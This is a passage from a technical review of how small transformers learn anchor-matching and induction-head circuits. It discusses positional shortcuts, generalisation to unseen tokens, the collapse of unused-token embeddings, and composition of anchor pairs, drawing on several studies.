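In all these tasks the anchor's position varies at random, but Kawata and colleagues studied what happens when it follows a pattern. Their training sequences have two equal gaps of ℓ noise items, so the answer is always halfway along and a model can find it without matching the anchors. In the test sequences, the researchers move the first anchor so that the gaps differ and this shortcut usually fails.

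The analysis uses a simplified transformer with one attention layer. The vector at each position has separate blocks for the position, the current token and the previous token. The third block supplies the information that a previous-token head would provide, so the model starts with half of the induction circuit in place. All weights begin at zero. Training then takes one large gradient step on the matrix that determines what the head writes, and one on the matrix that determines where it attends.

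This is simple enough to work out what the attention matrix contains afterwards. In the notation used above for the induction circuit, with one anchor *w*, one gap ℓ and some cross terms left out, it is proportional to

(1/T) p_T (p_{ℓ+2} + p_{ℓ+3})ᵀ + (1/T) e_w e′_wᵀ.

The part with the position vectors is the shortcut, which links the final position T to position ℓ + 2, which holds the answer, and to position ℓ + 3, where the answer is available as the previous token. The part with the token vectors is the induction head, which links a final *w* to any position right after another *w*. A single gradient step stores both because both fit the data, and the model's behaviour on unequal gaps depends on which is stronger.

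Varying the gap between training sequences changes the balance. A gap of 3 links position 9 to position 5, and a gap of 4 links position 11 to position 6. Each gap strengthens only its own positional link, but every sequence strengthens the same induction term. If gap ℓ has probability q_ℓ, its positional link gets a strength of about q_ℓ/ℓ. (The division by ℓ arises because an untrained head spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a longer sequence has a smaller effect on the gradient.) The induction term gets the sum of these strengths over all gaps. Kawata and colleagues call the strongest positional link divided by that sum the max-sum ratio:

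R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

If the gap is always 3, there is only one term, and R = (1/3)/(1/3) = 1. If the gap is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 8, the probabilities cancel and

R = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) ≈ 0.27.

The best positional link is now about a quarter as strong as the induction term. The researchers trained a model with 16 tokens and two anchors on each of these two sets of gaps and plotted the attention matrices. With the single gap, the link from position 9 to position 5 was strong and the induction term comparatively weak. With gaps from 3 to 8, the positional links were fainter and the induction term dominated.

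### Why more anchors make it harder

The calculation so far assumes a single anchor. Suppose instead each training sequence uses one of M equally likely anchors. The model has to store a separate match for each anchor, and only one sequence in M contributes to any given match, so each match gets 1/M of the strength. The positional links don't depend on which token is the anchor, so every sequence with the right gap still strengthens them. The strongest positional link is then about M × R times as strong as the match for any one anchor. For gaps from 3 to 8, M × R is 0.27 with one anchor, 0.55 with two and 1.1 with four.

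The main theorem makes this precise up to constant factors, using two thresholds for R that are both of order 1/M. If R is below the lower threshold, the trained model gives the right answer for every combination of gaps up to its maximum length. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on some test sequences. The proof constructs such a sequence by filling all the noise positions with the same token, so that attention to the halfway point returns that token. The theorem doesn't establish what happens between the thresholds or how large the constants are, so we can't use it to determine whether 0.27 is low enough for two anchors. A second version covers finite training sets and requires a number of sequences that grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size.

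Making short gaps rarer than long ones is a better way to lower R than using a wide range of gaps, because the division by ℓ gives the shortest gaps the strongest positional links. Kawata and colleagues look for the distribution with the smallest average ℓ² that satisfies R ≤ 1/M, since the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. This distribution uses the gaps from 1 to M with probabilities proportional to their length. For four anchors, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Every q_ℓ/ℓ then equals 0.1, so R = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, exactly the limit.

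The formula gives these values for some other choices:

| Gaps in training | R | Average of ℓ² |
|---|---|---|
| always 3 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 1 to 4, equally likely | 0.48 | 7.5 |
| 1 to 4, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 1 to 31, equally likely | 0.25 | 336 |
| 3 to 8, equally likely | 0.27 | 33 |
| 13 to 18, equally likely | 0.20 | 243 |

With equally likely gaps starting at 1, matching the R of the best distribution over four gaps would take 31 different gaps and more than thirty times the resources. The last two rows have six gaps each, and moving the whole range to longer gaps lowers R without widening the range.

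The least demanding distribution should be used as a recipe only with some caution. The proof of the thresholds assumes that every gap in training is at least 4, but three of the four gaps used here are shorter. The calculation also sets the unknown constant in the threshold to 1.

The difficulty with more anchors is specific to this setting. Each anchor has its own coordinate, perpendicular to all the others, so learning to match one doesn't help the model match another. The tests also use only trained anchors, so a larger set makes the task harder without any visible benefit. Training on more anchors could well help in a test on new ones.

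### What the wrong answers reveal

To check the theory, Kawata and colleagues trained the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences with equally likely gaps, for many gap ranges between 3 and 15. They tested each trained model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. When the lower end of the range was fixed, accuracy tended to rise as the upper end increased. With more anchors, the model needed a higher upper end to generalise. The theory predicts both trends.

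This test is somewhat easier than the theorem's. Each test sequence is as long as some of the training sequences, but never as short as the shortest. When all gaps are equally likely, the shortcut is strongest at the shortest training length, which is also the length of the failing sequence in the proof. A model could therefore score well on these maps and still fail at that length.

The researchers also looked at which wrong token the models returned. For example, a model trained on gaps from 3 to 8 might be tested on a sequence with two noise items before the first anchor and ten after the answer. The sequence has 15 tokens, and the answer is the fourth. A model that uses the shortcut returns the eighth token, since (15 + 1)/2 = 8.

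The theory also predicts that some models will return the fifth token, because the answer was fifth in the shortest training sequences, where positional signals are strongest. This error comes from one of the cross terms omitted from the formula above. The term links the anchor to the positions where answers appeared in training, regardless of sequence length. Like the induction term, it weakens as the number of anchors grows, so the error is most likely when there are few anchors.

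Both errors appeared in the trained models. The halfway error was more common when the range of gaps was narrow, and both declined as the upper end of the range rose. The counts include some cases in which the predicted wrong token was also the right one, so they slightly overstate how often the models used position. The errors are still better evidence of position use than a low score alone, because a model that had learned nothing would also do badly on unequal gaps, but its errors wouldn't cluster at two predictable places.

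### A more ordinary transformer

Taking one gradient step per matrix differs greatly from normal training, and supplying the previous token removes part of the circuit that a real model has to learn. Kawata and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a three-layer transformer that had feed-forward networks and received only tokens and positions. They trained all its weights together with AdamW, a standard optimiser, on 32,768 sequences with 32 tokens and a single anchor. The shortest gap ranged from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40.

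More varied gaps again gave higher accuracy on unequal gaps and fewer of the two positional errors, though the change was more gradual than in the simplified model. The researchers stopped each run once accuracy on ordinary sequences passed 90%, so the models were about equally accurate on those sequences but differed in how well they handled a moved anchor. Because training ended there, the experiment can't show whether the models with narrow ranges would have stopped using the shortcut with more training. The shortcut answers every training sequence correctly, so more training would have done little to change it.

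Kawata and colleagues describe the solution that works on unequal gaps as an induction head, but accuracy in this experiment can't establish that. With only one anchor, a model could mark the item after that particular token, as in the shift-and-broadcast circuit, without comparing the anchor with the last token.

The paper's "out-of-distribution" tests change positions but never introduce a new anchor. In the simplified model, the induction term contains only products for trained anchors, so with a new anchor the model would rely mainly on the positional links. It could still give the right answer whenever the two gaps were equal, so a test on new anchors would also need unequal gaps.

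The dependence on training data also appears in tasks without anchors. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues study the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network. They prove that a simplified transformer learns the general algorithm only if most training examples are small enough for it to solve.

### Control tokens that switch the task

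Varied positions may not be enough when the anchors stand for several different operations. Gros (2025), in *Small transformer architectures for task switching*, trained small networks on an endless stream of numbers in which occasional control tokens change the rule for the next number. After 3 and 4, the next number is 5 under "increment" and 7 under "addition", which adds the last two numbers. "Reverse copy" repeats the stream backwards from the control token. The fourth control token, "context", raises the step size if the current task is increment and otherwise repeats the current control token. Results wrap around, so with 16 numbers, 15 + 1 gives 0. A new control token arrives at random after three to nine numbers, so the current task can't be identified from any fixed position.

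A standard transformer with 60 layers reached only 45% accuracy on the full problem, where guessing would give about 6%. Gros also tried smaller sets of tasks and a different formula for attention:

| Tasks in the stream | Standard attention | Expressive attention |
|---|---|---|
| all four | 45% | 58% |
| increment, addition, reverse copy | 48% | 70% |
| increment, reverse copy | 84% | 92% |
| increment, addition | 80% | 99% |

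Standard attention weights a token by the exponential of *z*, the match between query and key. Expressive attention uses z²/(1 + z²) instead. This weight is zero when query and key are perpendicular, whereas the standard weight is smallest when they point in opposite directions. A vector has many perpendicular directions and only one opposite, so Gros argues that the new formula gives a model more ways to ignore a token.

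The other change was to give each position its own set of weights. With standard attention, this version scored modestly, about the same as an LSTM and a fully connected network. With expressive attention, it reached about 95% and was the only model in the comparison to do well. It had 1.3 million parameters, compared with 240,000 for the standard transformer, but size can't be the whole explanation because the version with standard attention was just as large.

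The fully connected network of Zhang and colleagues also has separate weights for each position, and there they probably did harm. The data may explain the difference. Gros describes no split that keeps certain numbers out of certain positions during training, so no numbers are withheld from weights that learn each position separately.

Gros concludes that standard transformers cannot solve this problem, but that claim is too broad for the evidence. His models represent each token with only 20 numbers, shared among four attention heads, while the two-layer model that Zhang and colleagues analysed uses 400. He names the small number of parameters as a possible cause. The standard model also fell short on increment and addition alone, where it needs only the last two numbers and the current control token. Reverse copy is harder because the model must use the anchor and the position together.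 It has to look back zero places for the first number, two for the second and four for the third, counting from wherever the control token stood.

The paper reports only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the models failed to identify which control token was in force or followed the right one but carried out the operation incorrectly. Comparing the wrong outputs with what the other operations would have given, much as Kawata and colleagues did with positions, would show which happened.

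## Does the skill carry over to anchor tokens never seen in training?

A small transformer can learn to match tokens that did not appear in its training data, but with ordinary training it often doesn't. When it fails, it may not have learned a general procedure, or it may have learned one but lack a usable vector for the new token.

Suppose a model has trained on reading comprehension with 1 to 7 as anchors and the numbers from 20 to 100 as items. A new anchor could then be new in several ways:

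| Test sequence | New anchors | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 36, 47, 81, 7, 22, 1, 64, 47) | 47, familiar as an item | 81 |
| (5, 36, 8, 81, 7, 22, 1, 64, 8) | 8, absent from training | 81 |
| (8, 36, 9, 81, 10, 22, 11, 64, 9) | 8, 9, 10 and 11, all absent | 81 |

When a sequence contains several tokens absent from training, the model also has to tell them apart. Zhang, Bietti, Kawata and their colleagues ran none of these tests in the experiments described above, because every anchor they tested had also been an anchor in training. The nearest evidence comes from tasks with letters, logical symbols and random vectors, where researchers tested symbols that the model had not trained on.

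### A familiar token in a new role

The closest study to the case of 47 is *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?* (2022). Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan fine-tuned T5, a pretrained transformer, on four exercises with strings of letters. In one, the word "copy" or "reverse" before the string acted as an anchor by selecting the operation to perform. The other three were classification exercises in which the model had to determine whether one string copies or reverses another, whether a string is a palindrome, or whether any letter occurs more than once.

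The researchers divided the letters into two sets of ten. In the easier test, T5 trained on one set and had to handle the other. In the harder test, each set went with one class during training. T5 might copy only strings from one set and reverse only strings from the other, and the test then switched the sets. In some runs, 1% or 10% of the training strings broke this pattern. The table gives the accuracy for both classes of each exercise:

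| Exercise | New letters | Switched sets | Switched, 1% exceptions | Switched, 10% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy / reverse | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.75 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| detect copy / reversal | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| palindrome / none | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.02 | 0.90 / 0.91 |
| repetition / none | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.27 / 0.12 | 0.30 / 0.10 |

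T5 had little trouble with letters that were new to the exercise. It already had embeddings for them, and the researchers suspect that pretraining had also taught it to reproduce letters. A small transformer trained from scratch lacks this pretraining, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive evidence about 47.

Without exceptions, accuracy on the classification exercises with switched sets was 10% or less, where guessing would give 50%. A model can only score that low by consistently following a wrong rule, in this case something like "letters from this set mean palindrome". T5 could detect palindromes in unfamiliar letters, so it had the ability, but the training data contained an easier cue.

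An anchor task with anchors from 1 to 8 and items from 20 to 100 has a similar cue, because each token's number shows whether it is an anchor or an item. A model trained on such data might not treat 47 as an anchor, even if its matching head could process it as one.

Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues doubt that even success on new letters proves the model has an abstract rule, meaning one that refers to no particular inputs. An example is "map any input to itself", as opposed to "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*". A model might get the same results by comparing embeddings number by number. If it has learned from the vector (0, 1) that 0 matches 0 and 1 matches 1, it can also recognise that (1, 0) equals itself. But in an anchor task, such a comparison is a general rule as long as it works for any token with an ordinary embedding.

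### Recognising a new symbol and producing one

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, study symbols that are completely absent from training. They define tasks by templates, which are strings with Greek letters as placeholders for arbitrary symbols. In the simplest task, strings of the form αα have the label +1 and strings of the form αβ have the label −1. A model might train on AA, BB and AB and then have to label CC and CD. Another of their examples is a short program:

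α = "γ"; β = "δ"; print(α) → γ.

Together with the version that ends in print(β), this is reading comprehension with two anchors.

When the labels are numbers, they prove that a transformer can generalise to new symbols. Let f̂(x) be the model's output for a string x and f\*(z) the correct label for its template z. After training on *n* strings, the error is at most

|f̂(x) − f\*(z)| ≤ C √(log(1/δ)/n) + C √(1/ρ)

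with a probability of at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn), where C and c are constants that depend on the task and the model's settings. The quantity ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. It is one divided by the highest probability with which any single symbol appears in a template's placeholders.

If the symbols for αα and αβ are drawn uniformly from an alphabet of 1,000, each symbol appears in one αβ string out of 500, so ρ = 500 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.045. With an alphabet of eight, ρ = 4 and √(1/ρ) = 0.5. More training strings would not reduce this term, because *n* affects only the other one. A version of reading comprehension with numerical labels and four of eight anchors in each sequence would have a ρ of at most 2, so the theorem guarantees very little for a set of anchors that small.

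The proof also assumes that the model has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward network, both infinitely wide. The feed-forward network uses a cosine function to simplify the mathematics. Training changes only the last set of weights, in infinitely small steps, and leaves all earlier weights at their random starting values. No string may fit two templates, and every string must end with the same special token.

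In this setting, the output for a new string depends on how similar the string is to each training string. For a fully connected network, similarity depends only on how many positions hold the same symbol in both strings. CC and CD share no symbols with AA, BB or AB, so the network has no basis for giving them different labels. Attention also compares the positions within a string. If the rows of a matrix X represent the string's symbols, XXᵀ contains these comparisons. It is all ones for both AA and CC, and the identity matrix for both AB and CD. The transformer can therefore treat CC like AA even though C never appeared in training.

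Copying a new symbol is harder. Boix-Adserà and colleagues consider the simplest case, in which the model only has to repeat its input. It trains on A → A and B → B and is tested on D → D. For a model that has only an attention layer and uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, they prove that early training barely helps it copy D when the embedding dimension is large. Training adds products such as e_A e_Aᵀ and e_B e_Bᵀ to the output-value matrix, and D's embedding is nearly perpendicular to the vectors in them. A matching head can be limited to its trained anchors for the same reason. The proof covers only the very beginning of training, but in their experiments copying also gets worse as the dimension grows.

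In a classification task, the correct output is a label the model has often produced, and the new symbol only has to match its own copy. A new anchor in reading comprehension is closer to this easier case, because the answer is a familiar item. But the circuit still has to copy the anchor internally from its own position to the next, and the weights for that step were also trained only on familiar tokens. A new key item poses the full copying problem.

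As a remedy, Boix-Adserà and colleagues add two trainable numbers to each attention head, *a* and *b*. In the notation used above for the induction circuit, the changes are

W_QK → W_QK + aI  and  W_OV → W_OV + bI,

where I is the identity matrix. The first adds *a* times the overlap between two vectors to their attention score, which makes it easier for any token to match its own copies. The second lets the head pass on *b* times the attended vector unchanged. All tokens share these two numbers, so what the model learns from A and B also applies to D. The researchers prove that with *b*, the error on D falls from the start of training.

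In experiments, the modifications cut the training data needed for template tasks about tenfold. They also slightly improved GPT-2's predictions of Wikipedia text, and added 288 parameters to a model of 117 million. Some heads in the unmodified pretrained GPT-2 already had weights that resemble an added identity matrix, which suggests that training on enough text can produce something similar.

### Can one layer do it?

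A theorem by Chen and Zou (2024), in *What Can Transformer Learn with Varying Depth?*, seems to contradict this result. They also study template tasks and prove that a transformer with one attention layer must mislabel at least one string, however many heads it has. A transformer with two attention layers and one head in each can label every string correctly.

For the templates αα and αβ, a short calculation shows what goes wrong. Chen and Zou's model has no feed-forward network, and its attention weights do not have to add up to one. It also always predicts from the same final token. Its preference for "same" over "different" is therefore a sum with a separate term for each position (any constant can go into either term):

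S(xy) = g(x) + h(y).

It follows that

S(AA) + S(BB) = g(A) + h(A) + g(B) + h(B) = S(AB) + S(BA).

A correct model needs a positive preference for AA and BB and a negative one for AB and BA, so the two sides cannot be equal. The same kind of layer can give each of the four strings its own label, but it can't group them by whether their symbols match.

The theorems differ mainly in whether the model has a feed-forward network. Boix-Adserà and colleagues include one, while Chen and Zou leave it out. A feed-forward network can respond to a combination of the two terms, so the sums no longer constrain the final answer.

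The theorems also differ in what they cover. Chen and Zou ask whether any weights exist that label every string correctly, not whether training would reach them. By "generalise" they mean labelling every string of a template correctly, and they withhold no symbols from training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that training succeeds on withheld symbols, but only for an infinitely wide network and up to a small error.

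Chen and Zou's experiments agree with their theorem. One-layer models did no better than guessing on templates, while two-layer models learned them quickly. In a trained two-layer model, the first layer linked equal tokens, such as the two As in AAB. This gives the model the information it needs to recognise a template. Chen and Zou prove a similar result for an anchor task in which questions and answers alternate and the last question repeats an earlier one. A one-layer model must fail in at least one case, but two layers are enough to solve the task.

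### Unused tokens become alike

A model's vocabulary may include tokens that never appear in its training data. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) show in *To See the Unseen* that the unembeddings of these tokens move from their random starting values towards each other, until they are almost the same vector.

Let W_i and W_j be the unembeddings of two tokens that are never the correct output. Lazić and colleagues prove that after one step of gradient descent, the new vectors W_i′ and W_j′ satisfy

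‖W_j′ − W_i′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + η r² p) ‖W_j − W_i‖.

Here η is the step size and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. The number r is an upper limit on the length of the model's final vectors, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token on any training example. The distance is certain to shrink whenever

r² p < λ.

Unused tokens are always wrong answers, so training pushes their unembeddings away from the model's final vectors. Any two unused tokens get almost the same push, so the difference between their unembeddings barely changes, except that weight decay shrinks it. The pushes differ only if the model gives the two tokens different probabilities, and r²p limits the size of this effect. Once the model has learned never to predict either token, p is close to zero and each step multiplies the difference by about 1 − λη. For example, with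 weight decay λ = 0.01 and learning rate η = 0.1, less than 1% of the difference would be left after 5,000 steps.

The condition can be quite strict. Layer normalisation rescales the final vector, which makes r² about equal to the number of dimensions unless it also learns its own scale. With 1,024 dimensions and λ = 0.001, as in the experiments described below, p would have to be under one in a million.

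The proof covers only plain gradient descent, but Lazić and colleagues found the same collapse in models trained with AdamW. It was stronger with layer normalisation and with more weight decay, but it also appeared without weight decay. The inequality doesn't explain that last result, because without weight decay it allows the distance to stay the same or grow. The collapse may still occur because the shared pushes add the same vector to every unused token, which makes the tokens point in increasingly similar directions even if the distance between them doesn't change.

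If a model has separate embeddings and unembeddings, the collapse affects only its outputs. Many models use one matrix for both, however, and then unused tokens also look nearly the same as inputs. Google's Gemma 3 models share the matrix in this way, and their vocabulary includes 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues compared these with 100 randomly chosen ordinary tokens by their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models:

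| Gemma 3 model | Unused tokens | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12 billion | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 27 billion | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The collapse is weaker in the larger models, which also have more embedding dimensions, but even in those models the embeddings of unused tokens are much more alike than those of ordinary tokens.

### One new symbol or all new symbols

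To see how this affects reasoning, Lazić and colleagues trained transformers on small logic problems. A problem might contain the rule "If A then B", the fact A and the question whether B is true. The model must write out its reasoning one rule at a time, then answer yes or no. Each problem has 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules. The models have ten layers and 60 to 75 million parameters, much larger than those in most anchor experiments.

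The researchers trained models with 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 distinct tokens and held out another 100. They tested each model with familiar tokens, with a new token replacing only the one in the question's position (and any other occurrences of it), and with all tokens new.

The researchers also varied how they handled the model's embeddings. In some runs they trained the embeddings as usual, and in others they froze them at their random starting values. In further runs they reset the embeddings to new random values every 100 steps, either throughout training or only for the first 10,000 of 50,000 steps.

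Half of the models had an extra component called copy attention, which takes a weighted mixture of the original input embeddings and adds it just before the unembedding. Attending to a symbol then directly raises the probability that the model writes it. This mechanism is a more flexible version of the parameter *b*.

All versions did well on familiar symbols. On new ones, they differed considerably:

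| Embeddings | Standard model | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| trainable | fails with one new symbol and with all new | handles one new symbol if training symbols are varied enough, but fails with all new |
| frozen | generalises to new symbols, but less accurately or only with more training symbols | generalises to new symbols more accurately |
| reset throughout | generalises with enough training symbols | generalises |
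| reset for the first 10,000 steps | fails after the resets stop | generalises, except with 150 training symbols |

The standard model with trainable embeddings had learned never to write a token that was unused in training. If the new symbol was among the facts, the model often left it out of its reasoning, and if it was in a rule, the model often wrote a familiar symbol instead. Most of its mistakes were answering "no" when the correct answer was "yes".

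Copy attention solved the problem when one symbol was new. Early in training, 600 training symbols were enough, but by the end only the model trained on 9,600 still generalised. When all the symbols were new, copy attention failed even with 9,600 training symbols. Lazić and colleagues attribute this failure at least partly to the collapse, because the model could now write new symbols but could hardly tell them apart.

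The same thing could happen in the anchor task. Suppose the embeddings of 8, 9, 10 and 11 have collapsed, and the test sequence is (8, 36, 9, 81, 10, 22, 11, 64, 9). Even a perfect matching head would match the final 9 to all four anchors almost equally well and spread its attention over 36, 81, 22 and 64. The model would then get the answer wrong despite having a fully general matching rule. A model may therefore fail on new tokens only because it has no distinct representations for them. This confusion cannot arise when only one anchor was absent from training, so a model might pass that test and fail one with several unseen anchors.

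An experiment with Gemma 3 supports this reading. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on logic problems, using English adjectives, letters or the unused tokens as the 80 symbols. Accuracy reached about 90% in under 500 steps with adjectives or letters, and in about 5,000 steps with unused tokens. The problems were otherwise of the same kind, so the difference probably arises because the model must first learn usable vectors for the unused tokens.

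Collapse is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Models with copy attention and early resets still generalised when the unused tokens had collapsed again to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, apparently because their attention was sharp enough to pick up the small remaining differences. Freezing or resetting only the embeddings of the logical symbols also worked less well than doing so for all tokens. If the collapse of unused symbols were the only problem, the narrower treatment should have been enough. However, freezing all embeddings made small models noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

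One way to avoid unused tokens is to build new symbols from familiar ones. In a preliminary experiment, Lazić and colleagues trained models on symbols of up to five letters and tested them on new letter combinations. The models did well when the new symbols were no longer than those in training. Performance dropped when the symbols were one letter longer, and models trained on symbols of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer ones short.

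### Training with embeddings that keep changing

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether models depend on what their embeddings contain, by replacing a token's embedding with a random vector and checking whether the model could still solve the task. They call the ability to solve it structural in-context learning, because the model has to rely on the structure of the sequence.

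Their main artificial task uses invented nouns and adjectives, with the word "is" always directly before the adjective. If the sequence is "gluck is wug" and the query is "gluck", the model must identify "gluck" as the noun and then complete the pattern adjective, noun, noun, which gives "wug gluck gluck". If the query is "wug", the answer is "wug wug wug".

This is close to an anchor task with several tokens absent from training. The word "is" serves as a familiar anchor that marks the adjective, and the model has to match the query to its earlier occurrence. Lazić and colleagues say this work leaves out tasks that require copying symbols, but the model does have to output the new words here.

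With ordinary training on a vocabulary of 10,000 words, accuracy on random embeddings rose early and then fell to zero. The models could still use context for familiar words, so a test with only those words would have missed the loss. The rest of the network had probably come to rely on properties that only trained embeddings have. The collapse of unused tokens can't explain the failure, because the test used fresh random vectors that were distinct from each other.

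In the main experiments, 10% of the words could be either a noun or an adjective. When every word had a fixed role, the models never learned to use the context. As with T5's switched letters, if a model can predict a token's role from its identity, training does little to make it learn anything more general. Using the same numbers as both anchors and items in the training data would remove this cue.

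To preserve the ability, Anand and colleagues used active forgetting, a technique other researchers had developed for adding languages to a model. It resets all embeddings to random values at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps, so the network can't rely on particular embeddings. Accuracy on random embeddings became nearly perfect, but the model could no longer store useful information in its embeddings.

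Their own variant, temporary forgetting, stops resetting the embeddings after a certain number of steps and then trains them normally. They tested it on data where a few words are very common and most are rare. The resulting models tended to answer from stored knowledge for common words and from context for rare or new ones. A penalty on large weights, which earlier work had proposed for preserving in-context learning, did not help with new tokens.

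Lazić and colleagues had less success with temporary resets, which worked in their logic problems only when combined with copy attention. But they tried only one length for the reset phase, while Anand and colleagues searched for the best settings and found that short phases worked only some of the time. The logic problems also involve up to 20 new symbols instead of two. The results may therefore be compatible.

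Anand and colleagues found signs of the same pattern outside artificial tasks. In BERT models, which learn from ordinary English text, a simple classifier could tell from the internal vectors whether a random token stood in a noun's or an adjective's place. The classifier worked early in training but did no better than chance by the end. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 large for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of the tokens with random embeddings. The model became much better at simple syllogisms about an unknown term, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same text did not help.

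### When every key is new

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, go further and do without a fixed vocabulary. Each element of a sequence is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution. The last vector is the query, and it is correlated with exactly one earlier vector at a random, hidden position t₀:

e = C e_{t₀} + noise.

The matrix C determines the correlation. In one setup, C is the identity matrix divided by 1.44, so the query is a smaller, noisy copy of the earlier vector. The model has to output the vector that came after the match, up to a fixed linear transformation and more noise.

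Gonon and colleagues put new vectors in every sequence because a model could memorise a fixed, finite set of keys and match only those, which would be anchor-specific retrieval. The matching vector also has no special mark to identify it.

Two-layer transformers learned the task almost as well as the noise allows. They developed a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second, and the error dropped sharply just as these heads appeared. Other experiments varied the architecture, with up to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Some settings prevented learning, but every model that solved the task had both kinds of head. Ordinary training can therefore produce retrieval that carries over to new anchors when no narrower method solves the task.

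The learned circuit also helped with other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the attention layers of a trained model and gave it new input and output layers for a task with handwritten characters. The adapted model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a new model needed. The new input layer could learn to convert the characters into a form that suited the old circuit, so this isn't quite a test on unseen anchors.

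Random vectors also avoid the two main difficulties with new tokens. The model outputs a vector directly, so it needs no unembedding for an item it has never produced. A new vector also comes from the same distribution as the training vectors, whereas the embedding of an unused token may have collapsed.

The number of dimensions also matters. One of the Gaussian setups has only 16, so 16 linearly independent training vectors cover every direction a new vector could point in. A short list of anchors in hundreds of dimensions leaves most directions uncovered, which is why a matching head can give a new anchor such a low score.

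## Does the model combine familiar anchors into pairs it has never seen?

A small transformer can combine two familiar anchors into a pair it never saw in training, but whether it does depends heavily on the training setup. With the same data, a model that starts from small random weights tends to learn what each anchor does and apply both operations. A model that starts from larger weights tends to treat the two anchors as a unit and give a new pair the answer it learned for the same anchors in reverse order.

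### Fifteen pairs out of sixteen

In the composite task from the anchor-function paper, two neighbouring anchors follow the key item, and the model must apply both of their operations. In the preprint, anchor 1 adds five, 2 adds one, 3 subtracts two and 4 subtracts five. In the sequence (20, 95, 72, 1, 2, 93, 83, 77, 84), the key item is 72, so the answer is 72 + 5 + 1 = 78. The anchors always come in pairs, so the training data never directly show what a single anchor does.

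Four anchors form 16 ordered pairs, and Zhang and colleagues trained models on 15 of them. For these 15, accuracy on new combinations of item and position always reached 100%. Accuracy on the missing pair was usually lower and rose much later in training.

Model depth affected the intermediate steps. The training loss counts only the last prediction, so a model can output anything at earlier positions. On the sequence above, a ten-layer model output 82 at anchor 1, then 78 from anchor 2 to the end. The 82 is 72 + 5 + 5, which applies anchor 1's operation twice and would be the right answer for the pair (1, 1). At anchor 2, the model in effect replaced one +5 with anchor 2's +1. The ten-layer model used a single sequence of steps like this for each pair, while smaller models used several for the same pair. Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open.

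A variant of the task puts noise items between the two anchors. Given the key item 40 and an anchor that adds one, the model output 41 and kept outputting it through the noise, which looks like an intermediate result held until the second anchor arrives. The training data didn't force the model to use the correct intermediate result, because the first anchor always came from one set and the second from another. A model could have added ten too much at the first anchor and subtracted it at the second.

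These outputs suggest that the model composes the operations, but its accuracy on the missing pair has a simpler possible explanation. Additions give the same total in either order, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same answer. Unless the missing pair was one anchor repeated, the training data included the reversed pair with the correct output. A model that ignores the order of the anchors would therefore pass the test without having learned what either of them does.

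In the same paper's synonym experiment, the transformer struggled with unseen pairs whose mirror images were also missing from training. The training data contained every ordered pair of two different anchors from 1, 2, 4 and 9 except (4, 9) and (9, 4). The transformer still struggled with these two when it had more data on the other ten.

Zhang and colleagues then added a new anchor, 3, that does the same thing as 9, and trained the model on pairs that combine 3 with 1, 2 and 4. They kept 100 sequences for each pair with a 9 and divided the rest equally among the other 12 pairs, so each of those had 300 sequences in a training set of 4,000. With enough data, the model now answered (4, 9) and (9, 4) correctly, slightly later than it learned (4, 3) and (3, 4).

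The likely reason is that 9 and 3 behave identically next to 1 and 2. If the model represents them alike, whatever it learns about (4, 3) also applies to (4, 9). This is generalisation to a new pair, but it works by treating 9 as equivalent to 3. The model could do this without separating the 4's operation from its partner's.

### Composing or copying the mirror pair

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tests the two explanations in a setup where they predict different answers for the pair (4, 3). Anchors 1, 2 and 3 have the same operations as before, but 4 now subtracts eight. The researchers left (4, 3) out of training and deliberately trained the model to subtract six for its mirror image, (3, 4), instead of the correct ten.

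The table shows how much each pair changes the key item:

| First anchor | then 1 | then 2 | then 3 | then 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | +6 | +3 | −3 |
| 2 | +6 | +2 | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | +3 | −1 | −4 | −6 (composing would give −10) |
| 4 | −3 | −7 | held out | −16 |

Suppose the test sequence is (81, 44, 60, 4, 3, 27, 95, 38, 72), where the key item is 60. A model that composes the two anchors subtracts eight and then two, which gives 50. A model that copies the mirror pair subtracts six, as it learned to do for (3, 4), and returns 54. Without the deliberate error, (3, 4) would also subtract ten, and both models would return 50.

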